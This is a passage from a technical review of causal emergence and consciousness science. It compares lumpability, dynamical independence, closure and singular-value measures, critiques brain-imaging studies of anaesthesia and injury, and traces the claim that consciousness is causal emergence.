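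A defender can answer that nature has other thresholds, such as the freezing point of water, and that the two scales are usually far apart in the worked examples, but the researchers built most of those examples to show a large gap. They did not build the yeast model for that purpose, and most of its 33 peaks in Φ were temporary, lasting on average 2.5 of the 8 states in the cell's cycle. Only five were present throughout. Because Φ depends on a system's current state, peaks can appear and disappear while every connection stays the same. These were local peaks, however, so they do not show that the highest one moved.

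## Macroscales that predict themselves

A macroscale can score higher than its microscale on effective information, CP or Φ. Some researchers use a more modest test, checking whether the macroscale's own past predicts its future as well as the full microscale does. By the data processing inequality, the macroscale can at best match the microscale on this test. A macroscale can be self-sufficient in this sense without having greater causal power, or have greater causal power without being self-sufficient, though the two are easy to confuse.

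### Lumpability

Suppose a screen shows the last two tosses of a fair coin, with the older toss on the left. At each new toss, the right-hand result moves to the left and the new result takes its place. With H for heads and T for tails, the transition matrix is:

| Present screen | Next: HH | Next: HT | Next: TH | Next: TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| HT | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
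| TH | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| TT | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A grouping of states is *lumpable* if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each group. Two ways of grouping the four screens give different results:

| Macrostate | Screens grouped as "heads" | Probability that the next macrostate is "heads" | Lumpable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newer toss | HH and TH | 0.5 from HH, 0.5 from TH | Yes |
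| The older toss | HH and HT | 1 from HH, 0 from HT | No |

The second grouping fails because the full screen already shows what the older toss will be at the next step, and the macrostate omits this. Someone who sees only the older toss sees a random series of heads and tails, with no sign that a better forecast is possible. The first grouping can't be used to predict its own future, but it passes because the full screen doesn't help predict the next toss either.

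If Hoel's test of dynamical consistency allows no discrepancy, it amounts to a test for lumpability. A grouping of states that gives the right probabilities for one step from every starting state also gives them for every later step. Like Eberhardt and Lee's remedy for effective information, lumpability doesn't require an intervention distribution.

### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, extend the idea to systems whose future depends on more than their present state. They call a macroscale Y *dynamically independent* of its microscale X if the history of X doesn't help to predict Y for someone who already knows the history of Y. With a minus sign for past history, the condition is that the following quantity, the *transfer entropy* from X to Y, is zero:

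$$T(X \to Y) = H(Y_t \mid Y_t^-) - H(Y_t \mid X_t^-, Y_t^-)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about Y that remains given its own past, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given the past of both. For the older toss on the screen, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For the newer toss, it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so that toss is dynamically independent. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had already suggested choosing macroscopic variables by minimising a similar quantity.

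Barnett and Seth's example is a galaxy. Its stars attract one another in complicated ways, but its future average position and total momentum can be predicted perfectly from their current values, without the position of any particular star. Most other summaries of the stars would not be predictable from their own current values alone.

Transfer entropy does not depend on how one describes the parts. The parity-keeping system lost its synergy when two new bits replaced the old ones in its description, but its parity is dynamically independent under either description. Barnett and Seth also rule out downward causation, because Y supervenes on X and so cannot improve a prediction made from X's own history.

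Barnett and Seth tested a search method on a simulated system of nine variables in three groups. The first group (two variables) influences the second (four), which influences the third (three), and no influence runs back. For each macroscale size from one to eight variables, they ran the search 100 times from random starting points. Only sizes two and six had a macroscale with zero transfer entropy. These were the first group alone and the first two groups together, the parts of the system that receive no influence from the rest. They show that, under mild conditions, every dynamically independent macroscale takes this form after a suitable change of coordinates.

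In linear systems whose next state depends only on the present one, Barnett and Seth expect exactly independent macroscales of every size, even when the influences among the variables are random. If the next state also depends on earlier states, they expect none except by coincidence. They therefore look for the macroscales with the least transfer entropy at each size.

The measure can also explain an odd result of the synergy theory, whose tests found emergence in parts that never interact. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) applies those tests to particles that move at random without affecting one another. When there are many particles, their centre of mass passes the tests for emergence and causal decoupling. The paper attributes this to the centre of mass being autonomous, since it follows its own random walk, and finds the centre of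 mass less emergent when the particles interact.

### Software in the natural world

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare a self-sufficient macroscale to a computer program. When a program runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on the electrons in the transistors that store them. To make this exact, they use *causal states*, which are groups of past histories that imply the same probabilities for the future. Causal states show what one has to remember about the past to predict as well as possible. Rosas and colleagues define three kinds of closure:

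| Closure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Informational | The macroscale's past carries as much information about the macroscale's future as the microscale's past does |
| Causal | Sorting the macroscale's pasts by what they imply for the macroscale's future gives the same states as sorting the microscale's pasts in this way |
| Computational | The macroscale's causal states are a coarse-graining of the microscale's causal states |

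They prove that informational closure and causal closure are equivalent, and informational closure is the same condition as dynamical independence. (Philosophers also use "causal closure" in a different sense, for the completeness of physics.) If the macrostate depends only on the present microstate, either condition implies computational closure, but the reverse is not true. Their counterexample has the same matrix as the coin screen. The microscale has two causal states, one for each value of the newer toss. The macroscale that records the older toss has only one, because its past reveals nothing about its future. Merging the two microscale states gives this single state, so the macroscale is computationally closed even though it lacks one bit of information about its own future.

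Lumpability is slightly stricter than informational closure. Suppose a system cycles through four states, a, b, c and d, with a and b grouped into one macrostate and c and d into the other. The present macrostate alone does not determine the next one, so the grouping is not lumpable. But the last two macrostates together do, so the macroscale is informationally closed.

Rosas and colleagues give the example of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule chosen at random moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability. If 10 of 40 molecules are on the left and that probability is one half, the number on the left falls by one with probability 0.125 and rises by one with probability 0.375. These probabilities are the same for all of the roughly 848 million arrangements that put 10 molecules on the left. An experimenter who wants to control the number therefore gains nothing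 by controlling individual molecules.

A *Hopfield network*, an example closer to the brain, is a simple model of memory in which each neuron is on or off and the connections store several patterns. The macroscale is a set of scores for how well the current activity matches each pattern. If 80 of 100 neurons match a pattern and 20 do not, its score is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. The input to every neuron depends only on these scores, so the macroscale is closed. Rosas and colleagues conclude that memory retrieval takes place at this scale, independently of individual neurons. The result is exact because the strength of each connection is a sum over the stored patterns, which need not be true in real brains.

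Rosas and colleagues concede that closure alone is too weak a criterion, because pure noise is closed and two copies of the same process count as separate macroscales. They therefore compare macroscales by their causal states. Noise has only one causal state, so it counts as trivial, and the copies count as the same computation.

A quantity that never changes may or may not be trivial. In a ring where each cell next takes the parity of itself and its two neighbours, each cell affects three cells, including itself, so the parity of the whole ring stays the same. Rosas and colleagues count this as a real computation that stores one bit. If each cell instead takes the parity of itself and one neighbour, it affects only two cells, so the ring's parity is always even after the first step and stores nothing.

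### Estimating emergence from singular values

Finding a good macroscale usually means searching a very large number of groupings. Zhang and colleagues avoid this search by using the singular values of the transition matrix, which measure how well the matrix preserves differences between states. If two states have identical rows, the matrix erases the difference between them, and at least one singular value is zero. The method estimates a gain in causal power but does not estimate closure.

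In the simplest version, Γ is the sum of the singular values. For a system of n states, Γ/n is at most 1, and it equals 1 only for a permutation, the one kind of matrix that can run backwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore use Γ/n as a measure of how reversible the system is. If only r of the singular values are above zero, the degree of causal emergence is

$$\Delta\Gamma = \frac{\Gamma}{r} - \frac{\Gamma}{n}$$

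This is how much the average rises when one drops the directions in which the matrix transmits nothing. Noise usually makes every singular value positive, so in practice the analyst has to set a threshold. The formula is easy to apply to small systems and to compare with the largest gains that any grouping achieves:

| System | Non-zero singular values | ΔΓ | Largest gain in EI | Largest gain in CP (determinism version) |
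|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states moving at random among themselves, one fixed | 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Two groups of four, random within each group | 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Screen with the last two coin tosses | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Four states, each leading to all four equally | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight states that each stay put | 1 (eight times) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measure agrees fairly well with CP in the first two rows and the last, but it finds emergence in the third and fourth, where no grouping increases EI or CP. In the fourth, no intervention on the system affects its future at any scale. In the third, the screen, the newer toss at one step determines the older toss at the next, so grouping the causes one way and the effects another would give a perfect one-bit connection. The singular values reflect this possibility, but a macroscale has to use the same grouping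 for both. Eberhardt and Lee had proposed coarse-graining causes and effects separately, and the measure fits their proposal better than it fits Hoel's theory.

The size of ΔΓ can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues report a ΔΓ of 2.23 for the ring of six AND gates. The average singular value is 0.32 at the microscale and 1, the maximum, at the macroscale, so no macroscale could raise this average by more than 0.68. They also prove that EI is at least log<sub>2</sub> Γ − log<sub>2</sub> n, but this bound is uninformative because it is never above zero.

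The method does better on a network of 100 nodes in five communities. Five singular values stand out, and ΔΓ is 0.56. When Zhang and colleagues used the corresponding directions to build a five-state macroscale, the average rose by 0.54, from 0.13 to 0.67, which is close to the estimate. The singular values are a quick way to judge whether a search is worthwhile, but they don't prove that a better macroscale exists.

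### Autonomy or added causal power

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel argues that lumpability and causal closure only identify which macroscales are valid compressions, and that finding out what a macroscale adds to the workings of the system requires a measure of causation. His test case is the last row of the table, a system of eight states that each lead only to themselves. Grouping them into two sets of four gives a macroscale that is completely consistent with the microscale, but it adds nothing because CP is already 1 at the microscale.

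Rosas and colleagues would judge this differently, because when a system has regions that it can't leave, they count the identity of the region as a non-trivial macroscopic quantity. The example is even less favourable to them than Hoel suggests, because all 4,140 ways to group the eight states are lumpable. Even an arbitrary grouping, such as one that puts the first, fourth and sixth states together, is closed. The remedy that Rosas and colleagues propose for noise and copies does not help here, since these groupings differ and most of them store information.

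Closure can be defended on the grounds that emergence originally meant autonomy. Barnett and Seth take their notion from the philosopher Mark Bedau, who in 1997 described emergent phenomena as arising from underlying processes and yet "somehow autonomous" from them. A flock of starlings seems to have a life of its own, but saying so doesn't imply that it has more causal power than the birds. Rosas and colleagues add that there is no agreed way to quantify causation. This point is serious because the gains in EI came from the choice of weights and many of the gains in CP came from the number of states, while lumpability depends on neither.

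Hoel also objects that measures based on mutual information change with the data, as they do for a ring of units that copy one another. This objection applies to closure estimated from recordings but not to lumpability checked on a known transition matrix. In recordings, a grouping may appear closed only because the states in which closure would fail never occurred. Rosas and colleagues accept that, unless the microscale is fully observed, their causal closure is only a claim about prediction.

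The two sides are closer in practice than the argument suggests, because Hoel discards inconsistent macroscales before he scores the rest. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, from November 2026, makes the separation between these two steps explicit. It uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to define emergence as a coarse-graining that is of an allowed kind, does more than rename things, and improves some chosen property. Closure belongs to the first condition and is not by itself evidence of emergence. The paper gives the sound reason that merging all the states into one always produces a closed macroscale, which nobody would call emergence.

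Its treatment of singular values is less reliable. It takes them as proof that some coarse-graining achieves the improvement they indicate. For the coin screen, they indicate that the average can rise from 0.5 to 1, but no grouping into two or more states achieves this.

The paper is more helpful on why the definitions disagree. One property it considers is *predictive efficiency*, the information a description carries about the future divided by the description's entropy. The full coin screen has an entropy of 2 bits and carries 1 bit about the future, so its efficiency is 0.5. Grouping screens by the newer toss keeps that 1 bit and halves the entropy, so the efficiency rises to 1. But the same grouping lowers EI from 1 bit to 0 and CP from 0.5 to 0, because the newer toss predicts the next screen but not the next newer toss. Whether the grouping is emergent therefore depends on which property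 is compared. The framework requires an improvement in whichever property is chosen, so anyone who thinks emergence is autonomy would reject the definition itself.

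## What has been measured in brains

No one has computed EI, CP or Φ across the scales of a real brain. Researchers have instead estimated quantities that can be calculated from recordings alone, chiefly the synergy between brain regions and the dynamical independence of large-scale patterns. When people lose consciousness under the anaesthetic propofol, measures based on synergy fall but dynamical independence rises, so whether an unconscious brain is less emergent depends on how emergence is defined.

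### Recordings from awake brains

Rosas and colleagues first applied their synergy theory to a brain in *Reconciling emergences*, using recordings from a macaque doing a reaching task. A grid of 64 electrodes recorded electrical activity from the surface of its left hemisphere. The researchers trained a program to estimate the position of the right wrist from the 64 signals and used this estimate as the feature V. The electrodes miss some of the relevant activity, so the wrist's actual position does not supervene on the recording and could not serve as V.

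At a delay of 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275, and V gave almost no information about any single channel (Γ was 0.049). Ψ stayed positive for delays of up to about 0.2 seconds. In one respect this was a hard test, because the double-counting that Sas and colleagues correct for gets worse with more channels. As a control, Rosas and colleagues retrained the program on time-shuffled wrist positions, and Ψ was significantly lower.

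The control shows that an arbitrary mixture of the channels would have scored lower, but it doesn't show that the channels interact. Suppose 64 signals never influence one another, and each has a correlation of 0.99 between one sample and the next. Their average has a Ψ of about 2.1 bits, by the calculation used earlier for ten independent quantities, which is higher than the Ψ measured in the monkey's cortex. A wrist moves smoothly, so a mixture of channels trained to follow it is likely to be smooth and predictable. The monkey was awake throughout, and nobody intervened on its brain. Rosas and colleagues call the analysis a proof of concept, and it has no bearing on consciousness.

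Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, applied EI to functional MRI (fMRI) scans of 830 people watching film clips. fMRI tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. A neural network learned to compress the signals into a few numbers, predict how those numbers would change, and expand the prediction back into full signals. Training favoured networks with high EI, provided that their predictions were accurate enough, because otherwise the network could have mapped every state to the same value. A single number was enough to represent the viewers' brain activity.

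The interventions in this study were simulated. The program reweighted the macrostates as though each had occurred equally often, but this cannot show what would follow a state that the brain never entered. The analyst also chooses how many numbers describe the macroscale, but can compare several choices. Since all the viewers were awake, the study shows only that the method runs on brain data.

Measures of this kind also depend on signal quality. In simulations by Yuan and colleagues, causal emergence grew when the researchers added noise to the measurements and shrank when they added it to the system's own dynamics. Grouping several noisy measurements averages out errors, which makes the macroscale look more deterministic than the underlying data, so a noisier scan could yield a higher measure of causal emergence for the same brain.

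### Severe brain injury

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2023), in *Reduced emergent character of neural dynamics in patients with a disrupted connectome*, compared 18 healthy people with 21 patients who had chronic disorders of consciousness after severe brain injury. Ten patients were in a vegetative state, and eleven were minimally conscious, meaning they occasionally showed signs of responding. From resting fMRI scans, Luppi and colleagues calculated the emergence capacity of each pair of brain regions, which is the synergistic information that the pair's present activity carries about its activity two seconds later. They then averaged this measure over all pairs.

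Healthy people had a higher average than either group of patients (F = 26.08, p < 0.001). The two patient groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.072). The measure therefore separated injured brains from healthy ones more clearly than it separated less conscious patients from more conscious ones. The result held after corrections for head movement and with a different division of the brain into regions.

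Two regions that never interact can still have emergence capacity, as the two coins do. If redundancy is defined as minimum mutual information, the capacity of such a pair equals the information that each region carries about its own future, so a lower value might mean only that each region had become less predictable. But the difference between patients and healthy people came from the downward part of emergence capacity, not the decoupled part. In a pair that does not interact, the downward part is negative under this definition and would rise towards zero as the regions became less predictable. In the patients it fell, which counts against lower predictability as the explanation.

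Brain injury may still explain the result, because damaged wiring could lower emergence and impair consciousness separately. When Luppi and colleagues simulated brain activity on the patients' damaged wiring, the simulations reproduced the changes they had found in the scans.

### Anaesthesia in people and other mammals

Anaesthesia avoids this problem because it wears off, so each person can be compared with themselves. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024), in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, scanned 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol, and looked for changes that also appeared in 22 patients. They divided the brain into 454 regions and computed the integrated information of every pair of regions.

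They used two formulas. The original takes the information that the pair carries about its future and subtracts what each region carries about its own. If two regions are exact copies, and each carries 1 bit about the future, the formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit, because it subtracts the shared bit twice. The corrected formula, Φ<sub>R</sub>, adds the shared bit back and gives 0. It also correctly gives 0 for two regions that never interact, as with the two coins.

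When measured with Φ<sub>R</sub>, some connections weakened in both the anaesthetised volunteers and the patients, and recovered when the volunteers woke. Almost all of these connections linked parts of the default mode network, a set of regions active in memory and thinking about oneself. Other connections strengthened, including some in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but those increases varied with the details of the analysis. With the original formula, the only changes shared by volunteers and patients were increases. Luppi and colleagues count this in favour of the corrected formula, which also had an independent mathematical justification, but the direction of the result still depended on the choice of formula. They add that Φ<sub>R</sub> between pairs of regions is not the Φ of a whole brain, and that they do not claim it causes consciousness.

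Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, then computed Φ<sub>R</sub> from fMRI scans of four species:

| Species | Number | Anaesthetic | Average Φ<sub>R</sub> compared with waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15 | Sevoflurane | Lower, and up again on recovery |
| Macaque | 5 | Sevoflurane, propofol or ketamine | Lower with each |
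| Marmoset | 4 | Sevoflurane, propofol or isoflurane | Lower with each |
| Mouse | 43, awake or anaesthetised | Halothane | Lower |
| Mouse | (same group) | Medetomidine with isoflurane | No significant fall |

The result was consistent across drugs and species, so the side effects of any one drug are unlikely to explain it. Giving an anaesthetic is also an intervention, although a crude one that acts on the whole brain. But the researchers calculated Φ<sub>R</sub> from spontaneous activity, without setting any region to a chosen state.

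In a more precise intervention, electrodes stimulated the central thalamus, deep in the brain, in two macaques anaesthetised with propofol. The animals woke while still receiving the drug. Φ<sub>R</sub> also rose, and the higher of two voltages had the greater effect on both Φ<sub>R</sub> and behaviour. Stimulating another part of the thalamus in one of the animals did not wake it. Φ<sub>R</sub> did not clearly change at the higher voltage but rose a little at the lower one, so a rise in Φ<sub>R</sub> is not enough to wake an animal.

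In this experiment, Φ<sub>R</sub> followed the state of the animal more closely than the amount of drug, but it is unclear whether that state is consciousness or arousal. Luppi and colleagues scored the macaques' behaviour from 0 (unresponsive) to 11 (fully awake). Four measures together explained 57% of the variation in the scores, and Φ<sub>R</sub> accounted for about half of that. But the scale measures responsiveness, and an unresponsive animal may be dreaming. Ketamine lowered Φ<sub>R</sub> in the macaques, yet people who are unresponsive under ketamine often describe vivid experiences afterwards.

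### Dynamical independence under three anaesthetics

Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia*, used this feature of ketamine to separate experience from responsiveness. They reanalysed electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, from 14 healthy people who had each received one of three anaesthetics until they stopped responding. Earlier work on realistic neural models had shown that dynamical independence varies with how integrated or separate the parts of a network are.

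Milinkovic and colleagues estimated the activity of 46 brain regions from 61 electrodes and fitted a linear model to it. For each size from two to nine variables, they searched for the macroscales with the least transfer entropy from the regions, starting from 100 random points. They took it as a sign of stable large-scale organisation if many of these searches ended at the same macroscale.

| Anaesthetic | People | Experience reported afterwards | Dynamical independence compared with waking | Searches ending at the same macroscale |
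|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 4 | None | Higher | Fewer |
| Xenon | 5 | None, apart from one vague sensation | Higher | Fewer |
| Ketamine | 5 | Dream-like | Lower | No reliable change |

Dynamical independence was highest in the people under propofol and xenon, so Milinkovic and colleagues conclude that emergence should not be equated with the level of consciousness. They suggest that consciousness instead needs large-scale patterns that are stable but still partly tied to the activity of the regions. They formed this hypothesis from the same data, so it needs testing on new data. Pure noise is also dynamically independent, so it matters how well each macroscale's past predicted its future, which they did not check.

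The statistics are weaker than the small p-values for dynamical independence suggest. Milinkovic and colleagues compared waking with anaesthesia by treating the 100 searches for each person as separate observations, but all of them explore a single fitted model of that person's brain. Running more searches would lower the p-value without adding information about the brain. When they treated people as the observations, the three drugs did not differ significantly overall in their effect on dynamical independence, although xenon and ketamine differed at all eight sizes. No direct comparison between drugs was significant for the stability of the macroscales, so the claim that ketamine preserves organisation better than the other two has little support.

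Searching through sizes is an advantage over analysing pairs of regions, but it did not single out one scale, because each drug shifted independence in the same direction at every size. The smallest scale was still the 46 regions the researchers had chosen to analyse.

### Noise that looks like a change in the brain

Both anaesthesia and brain injury can change the strength and regularity of brain signals, which raises the question of whether the balance of synergy and redundancy follows from that alone. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, give a simple example. Two correlated signals feed equally into a third, which also receives noise. In bits, with minimum mutual information as the measure of redundancy, the decomposition is:

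| Noise level | Total information | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

With little noise, more than half of the information is synergistic, but with a lot of noise only about a quarter is, even though the signals combine in the same way in both rows. Dividing synergistic information by the total therefore does not remove the effect of noise. Luppi and colleagues made this division in their study of brain injury, so their check does not rule out a difference in noise.

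Liardi and colleagues propose comparing each recording with many random systems that carry the same total information, and scoring it by the rank of its synergy among them. They tested this on recordings of the magnetic fields of people's brains under LSD (15 people), psilocybin (14) and ketamine (19), and after a placebo. The published version of *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* reports that raw synergy fell with all three drugs, as did every other kind of information. Relative to the random systems, synergy rose with all three. Two rival measures of redundancy also agreed better after this comparison. For the effect of psilocybin on synergy, the correlation between them rose from −0.44 to 0.79.

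The people in these experiments were conscious, so a fall in raw synergy does not show that someone has lost consciousness. An important open question for the synergy theory is whether synergy would still fall in anaesthesia and brain injury after this correction. *Synergy mediates long-range correlations in the visual cortex near criticality* also applies the correction to pairs of neurons, where differences in firing rate and the limited length of recordings can distort the results.

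### Why nobody has compared the scales of a real brain

Computing EI requires a transition matrix for the microscale, and even a modest recording has too many states to build one. If each of the macaque's 64 channels were either on or off, the system would have 2<sup>64</sup> states, or about 18 billion billion. Setting the brain into each state once, at one state per millisecond, would take 585 million years, and computing Φ would be harder still.

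Even with only ten elements, a recording can give a badly wrong estimate of EI. Ten on–off elements have 1,024 states, and their transition matrix has about a million entries. An hour of recording in steps of 100 milliseconds gives 36,000 transitions, or about 35 for each state if all of them occur equally often. If the elements flicker at random, the true EI is zero and the true entropy of each row is 10 bits. But 35 observations can include at most 35 different successors, so the measured entropy of each row is at most log<sub>2</sub> 35 = 5.1 bits, and the estimate of EI is almost 5 bits. A macroscale with two states has about 18,000 transitions for each state and almost no such error. EI would therefore appear much higher at the microscale, even though the system has no causal structure at any scale.

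Brain signals are continuous, and the original theory covers only systems with discrete states and time steps, as *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* notes before extending it. An analyst can classify the signals as "on" or "off", but the result then depends on the threshold. If unrecorded cells drive two recorded ones, the matrix of transition probabilities will also show an influence between the two that isn't there.

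The sensors limit how small a scale researchers can study. A region in an fMRI scan contains many millions of neurons, so an analysis of pairs of regions cannot show whether neurons or minicolumns matter more. Luppi and colleagues' study of brain injury used a time step of two seconds, at least six times as long as the grain of 30 to 300 milliseconds that researchers have associated with integrated information theory. *What it is like to be a bit*, which explains mental phenomena by decomposing integrated information, lists the right scale in space and time as an open question.

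### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would set the states of a piece of brain and record what followed. The nearest existing experiments deliver a magnetic pulse through the skull, or an electrical one inside it, and record the response. According to *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states* (2025), a review of this work, the response is simple and stays near the site of the pulse in deep sleep and under deep anaesthesia, while in the waking cortex it is a complex cascade of activity. These experiments intervene on the brain, and the responses track states of consciousness. But a pulse activates a large patch of tissue at once, and an experimenter can produce only a few patterns with it.

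An experiment on animals could be much more precise without requiring the full transition matrix. Suppose an experimenter can activate chosen cells in four small groups and record from all of them. Treating each group as active or silent gives 16 macrostates. The experimenter sets each macrostate 200 times in random order, using a different selection of cells each time. At one trial per second, the 3,200 trials would take less than an hour.

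The grouping is lumpable, at least for the patterns tested, if the next macrostate depends on which groups were active and not on which cells were. Otherwise, the grouping has left out something that makes a difference. The experimenter can then repeat the test with larger and smaller groups, giving the microstates the same probabilities at every scale so that no gain in score comes from weighting them differently. A simulation of non-interacting cells, with the same noise and number of trials, would show how much of each score is an artefact.

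To learn about consciousness, researchers would have to run such tests in states that differ in experience but not in arousal. They can deliver a pulse to a sleeping person, wake them and ask whether they were dreaming, then compare responses from the same stage of sleep with and without a dream. If the best scale differed between the two, the difference could not come from a drug and would be unlikely to come from arousal. Ketamine and xenon allow a second comparison, between unresponsive people who have experiences and unresponsive people who report none. Milinkovic and colleagues reanalysed recordings from a dataset that also includes magnetic stimulation sessions, so researchers could try a coarse version of this comparison without collecting new data.

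## The claim that consciousness is causal emergence

Suppose researchers found that groups of neurons had more causal power than single cells during dreams but not during dreamless sleep. This would link causal emergence to consciousness, but people make three different claims about the link. The *scale claim* is that conscious states belong to a scale at which causal power is high. The *necessity claim* is that nothing can be conscious without causal emergence. The *identity claim* is that consciousness is causal emergence, so whatever has one has the other.

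IIT makes a version of the scale claim, with Φ as its measure of causal power. Hoel told Big Think in 2025 that IIT was still the best theory available, partly because, unlike most of its rivals, it gives an answer about which scale to use. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) comes close to the necessity claim by treating the influence of a whole on its parts as necessary for consciousness, though it presents this influence as a form of causation, not emergence. It rejects the identity claim, which it finds in the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's 1969 work. Today people most often credit the identity claim to Hoel.

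### Tracing the identity claim

The website Closer to Truth catalogues theories of consciousness in its Landscape of Consciousness. Its entry *Hoel's Causal Emergence* quotes the theory in one sentence: "Consciousness is what it's like for information to be causally emergent." The entry cites Hoel's 2017 paper and 2023 book for this, without page numbers, and credits the 2017 paper with the statement that experience resides at the level where causal emergence peaks.

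Neither sentence is in the 2017 paper, *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, or in its 2016 preprint. The word "consciousness" appears in the published version only in the titles of cited works. The closest passages are a remark that Φ can peak at a macroscale and a proposal to measure EI in larger and larger groups of neurons to find the scale at which brain circuits work.

The book is also an unlikely source for the claim. In a summary of *The World Behind the World*, Hoel writes that "there is no well-supported theory of consciousness" and suggests that there may never be one. Kurt Gödel used statements that refer to themselves to prove that mathematics contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Because a science of consciousness involves science studying the scientists, Hoel suspects that it may run into a similar limit, but admits he has no proof. The summary mentions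 causal emergence only in an argument for free will. Turing Church's *The World Behind the World, by Erik Hoel* (2023), a review that quotes the book at length, describes the same division between the two topics. Yet the catalogue says that Hoel claims to have solved the *hard problem*, the problem of why physical processes come with any experience at all.

Popular accounts had already conflated causal emergence with consciousness. When Quanta Magazine reported on causal emergence in 2017, the Institute for Advanced Study, where Hoel was a visitor, described the theory as an explanation of "how consciousness and agency arise".

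Hoel's later statements move further from the identity claim. After more than a hundred scientists signed a letter in 2023 calling IIT pseudoscience, Hoel replied in *No current theory of consciousness is scientific* that none of its rivals was testable either. In *My New Org to Solve Consciousness (or Die Trying)*, a 2026 post announcing a research institute, he plans to narrow down what a falsifiable theory could look like before choosing one. Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that any theory that explains consciousness by a system's causal structure fails before anyone tests it. The identity claim is such a theory, so Hoel's current argument rules out the view that the catalogue credits to him.

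### Consciousness with and without emergence

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues discuss the relation in most detail, in *What it is like to be a bit* (2021). They assume that the corrected measure of integrated information, Φ<sub>R</sub>, shows how conscious a system is. Φ<sub>R</sub> includes all the synergy in a system and the information that one part transfers to another, but only information that the parts already hold synergistically counts as emergent. A system whose parts only passed information back and forth would therefore have Φ<sub>R</sub> without emergence. They conclude that consciousness can be emergent but does not have to be, which contradicts both the necessity claim and the identity claim.

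They also suggest that different mixtures of these terms correspond to different *modes of consciousness*, such as the loss of self that people report in deep meditation or under LSD. They mainly propose that having a self amounts to causal decoupling, in which a feature of the whole predicts its own future and no part does so alone. If so, LSD should reduce decoupling and leave Φ<sub>R</sub> intact. They support this with evidence that the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves, is rich in synergy and is disrupted by LSD. But they also allow that decoupling may stay the same while the brain misreads it. A scan showing no change in decoupling would fit this second possibility, so the experiment could not refute the proposal as a whole.

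The paper adds that everything with a self would be conscious, because decoupling is one of the terms in Φ<sub>R</sub>. This holds only if no other term is negative. If redundancy is measured by minimum mutual information, the two untouched coins have 2 bits of causal decoupling, but negative terms bring their Φ<sub>R</sub> to zero, so they would have a self but no consciousness. A rule that assigns no redundancy to independent parts avoids this result and is probably the best fix, but Luppi and colleagues have mostly used minimum mutual information in their brain studies.

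*What it is like to be a bit* takes no position on whether integrated information is identical to consciousness or merely accompanies it. On the weaker reading, measures of emergence correlate with consciousness and can help detect it, as a high temperature can help detect infection. The fall in Φ<sub>R</sub> under anaesthesia supports this reading, although the same fall might track arousal. The evidence also depends on how researchers choose their tests. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a survey in which only 15% of experiments on theories of consciousness challenged a theory, and 7% were designed to test more than one.

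### Systems that score too well

If consciousness is causal emergence, many unlikely things are conscious. The system with seven random states and one fixed state qualifies in the scale sense, with a gain of 0.46 bits. Gliders in the Game of Life qualify in the synergy sense, as does a pair of bits that keeps its parity. Quanta Magazine reported that researchers thought crystals and waves might qualify as well. *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2025) describes findings that causal emergence is generally greater in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. Oak trees are multicellular, so they too would probably rank above single-celled organisms, although someone who favours the identity claim might otherwise welcome that ordering.

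The identity claim also implies odd amounts of consciousness. The gain in EI grows with the size of the random group even though the macroscale stays the same, so on this claim adding noise to a system can make it more conscious. Measuring consciousness by the macroscale's own EI instead of the gain would avoid this, because that EI is 1 bit however large the group is. But a simple switch that stays where someone puts it also has an EI of 1 bit, with no emergence, so the theory would no longer be about emergence.

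IIT faces a similar problem. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* describes a 2015 workshop at which Aaronson pointed out that, by IIT's definition, a compact disc player running error-correcting codes could be far more conscious than a person. The example applies even more directly to causal emergence, since Hoel describes macroscales as error-correcting codes. The player recovers the same music from a clean disc and a slightly scratched one, so the music is a macroscale that filters out noise in the marks on the disc.

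IIT's defenders usually accept such results. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* says that, according to the theory, anything with a non-zero maximum of integrated information has experience. One can fairly answer an objection based on intuition by saying that nobody has reliable intuitions about the inner life of a disc player. But IIT also has an argument for accepting surprising results, because it derives Φ from what its proponents take to be essential features of experience. Hoel derived EI and CP from ideas about causation, which give no reason to expect experience wherever the scores are high.

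Luppi and colleagues offer a way to shorten the list. They note that most of the artificial systems that critics have used against IIT contain only transfer and no synergy, so a theorist who finds them implausible can leave transfer out of the measure. This won't help the identity claim with the parity example, because all the information there is persistent synergy.

### Rival measures and the scale of experience

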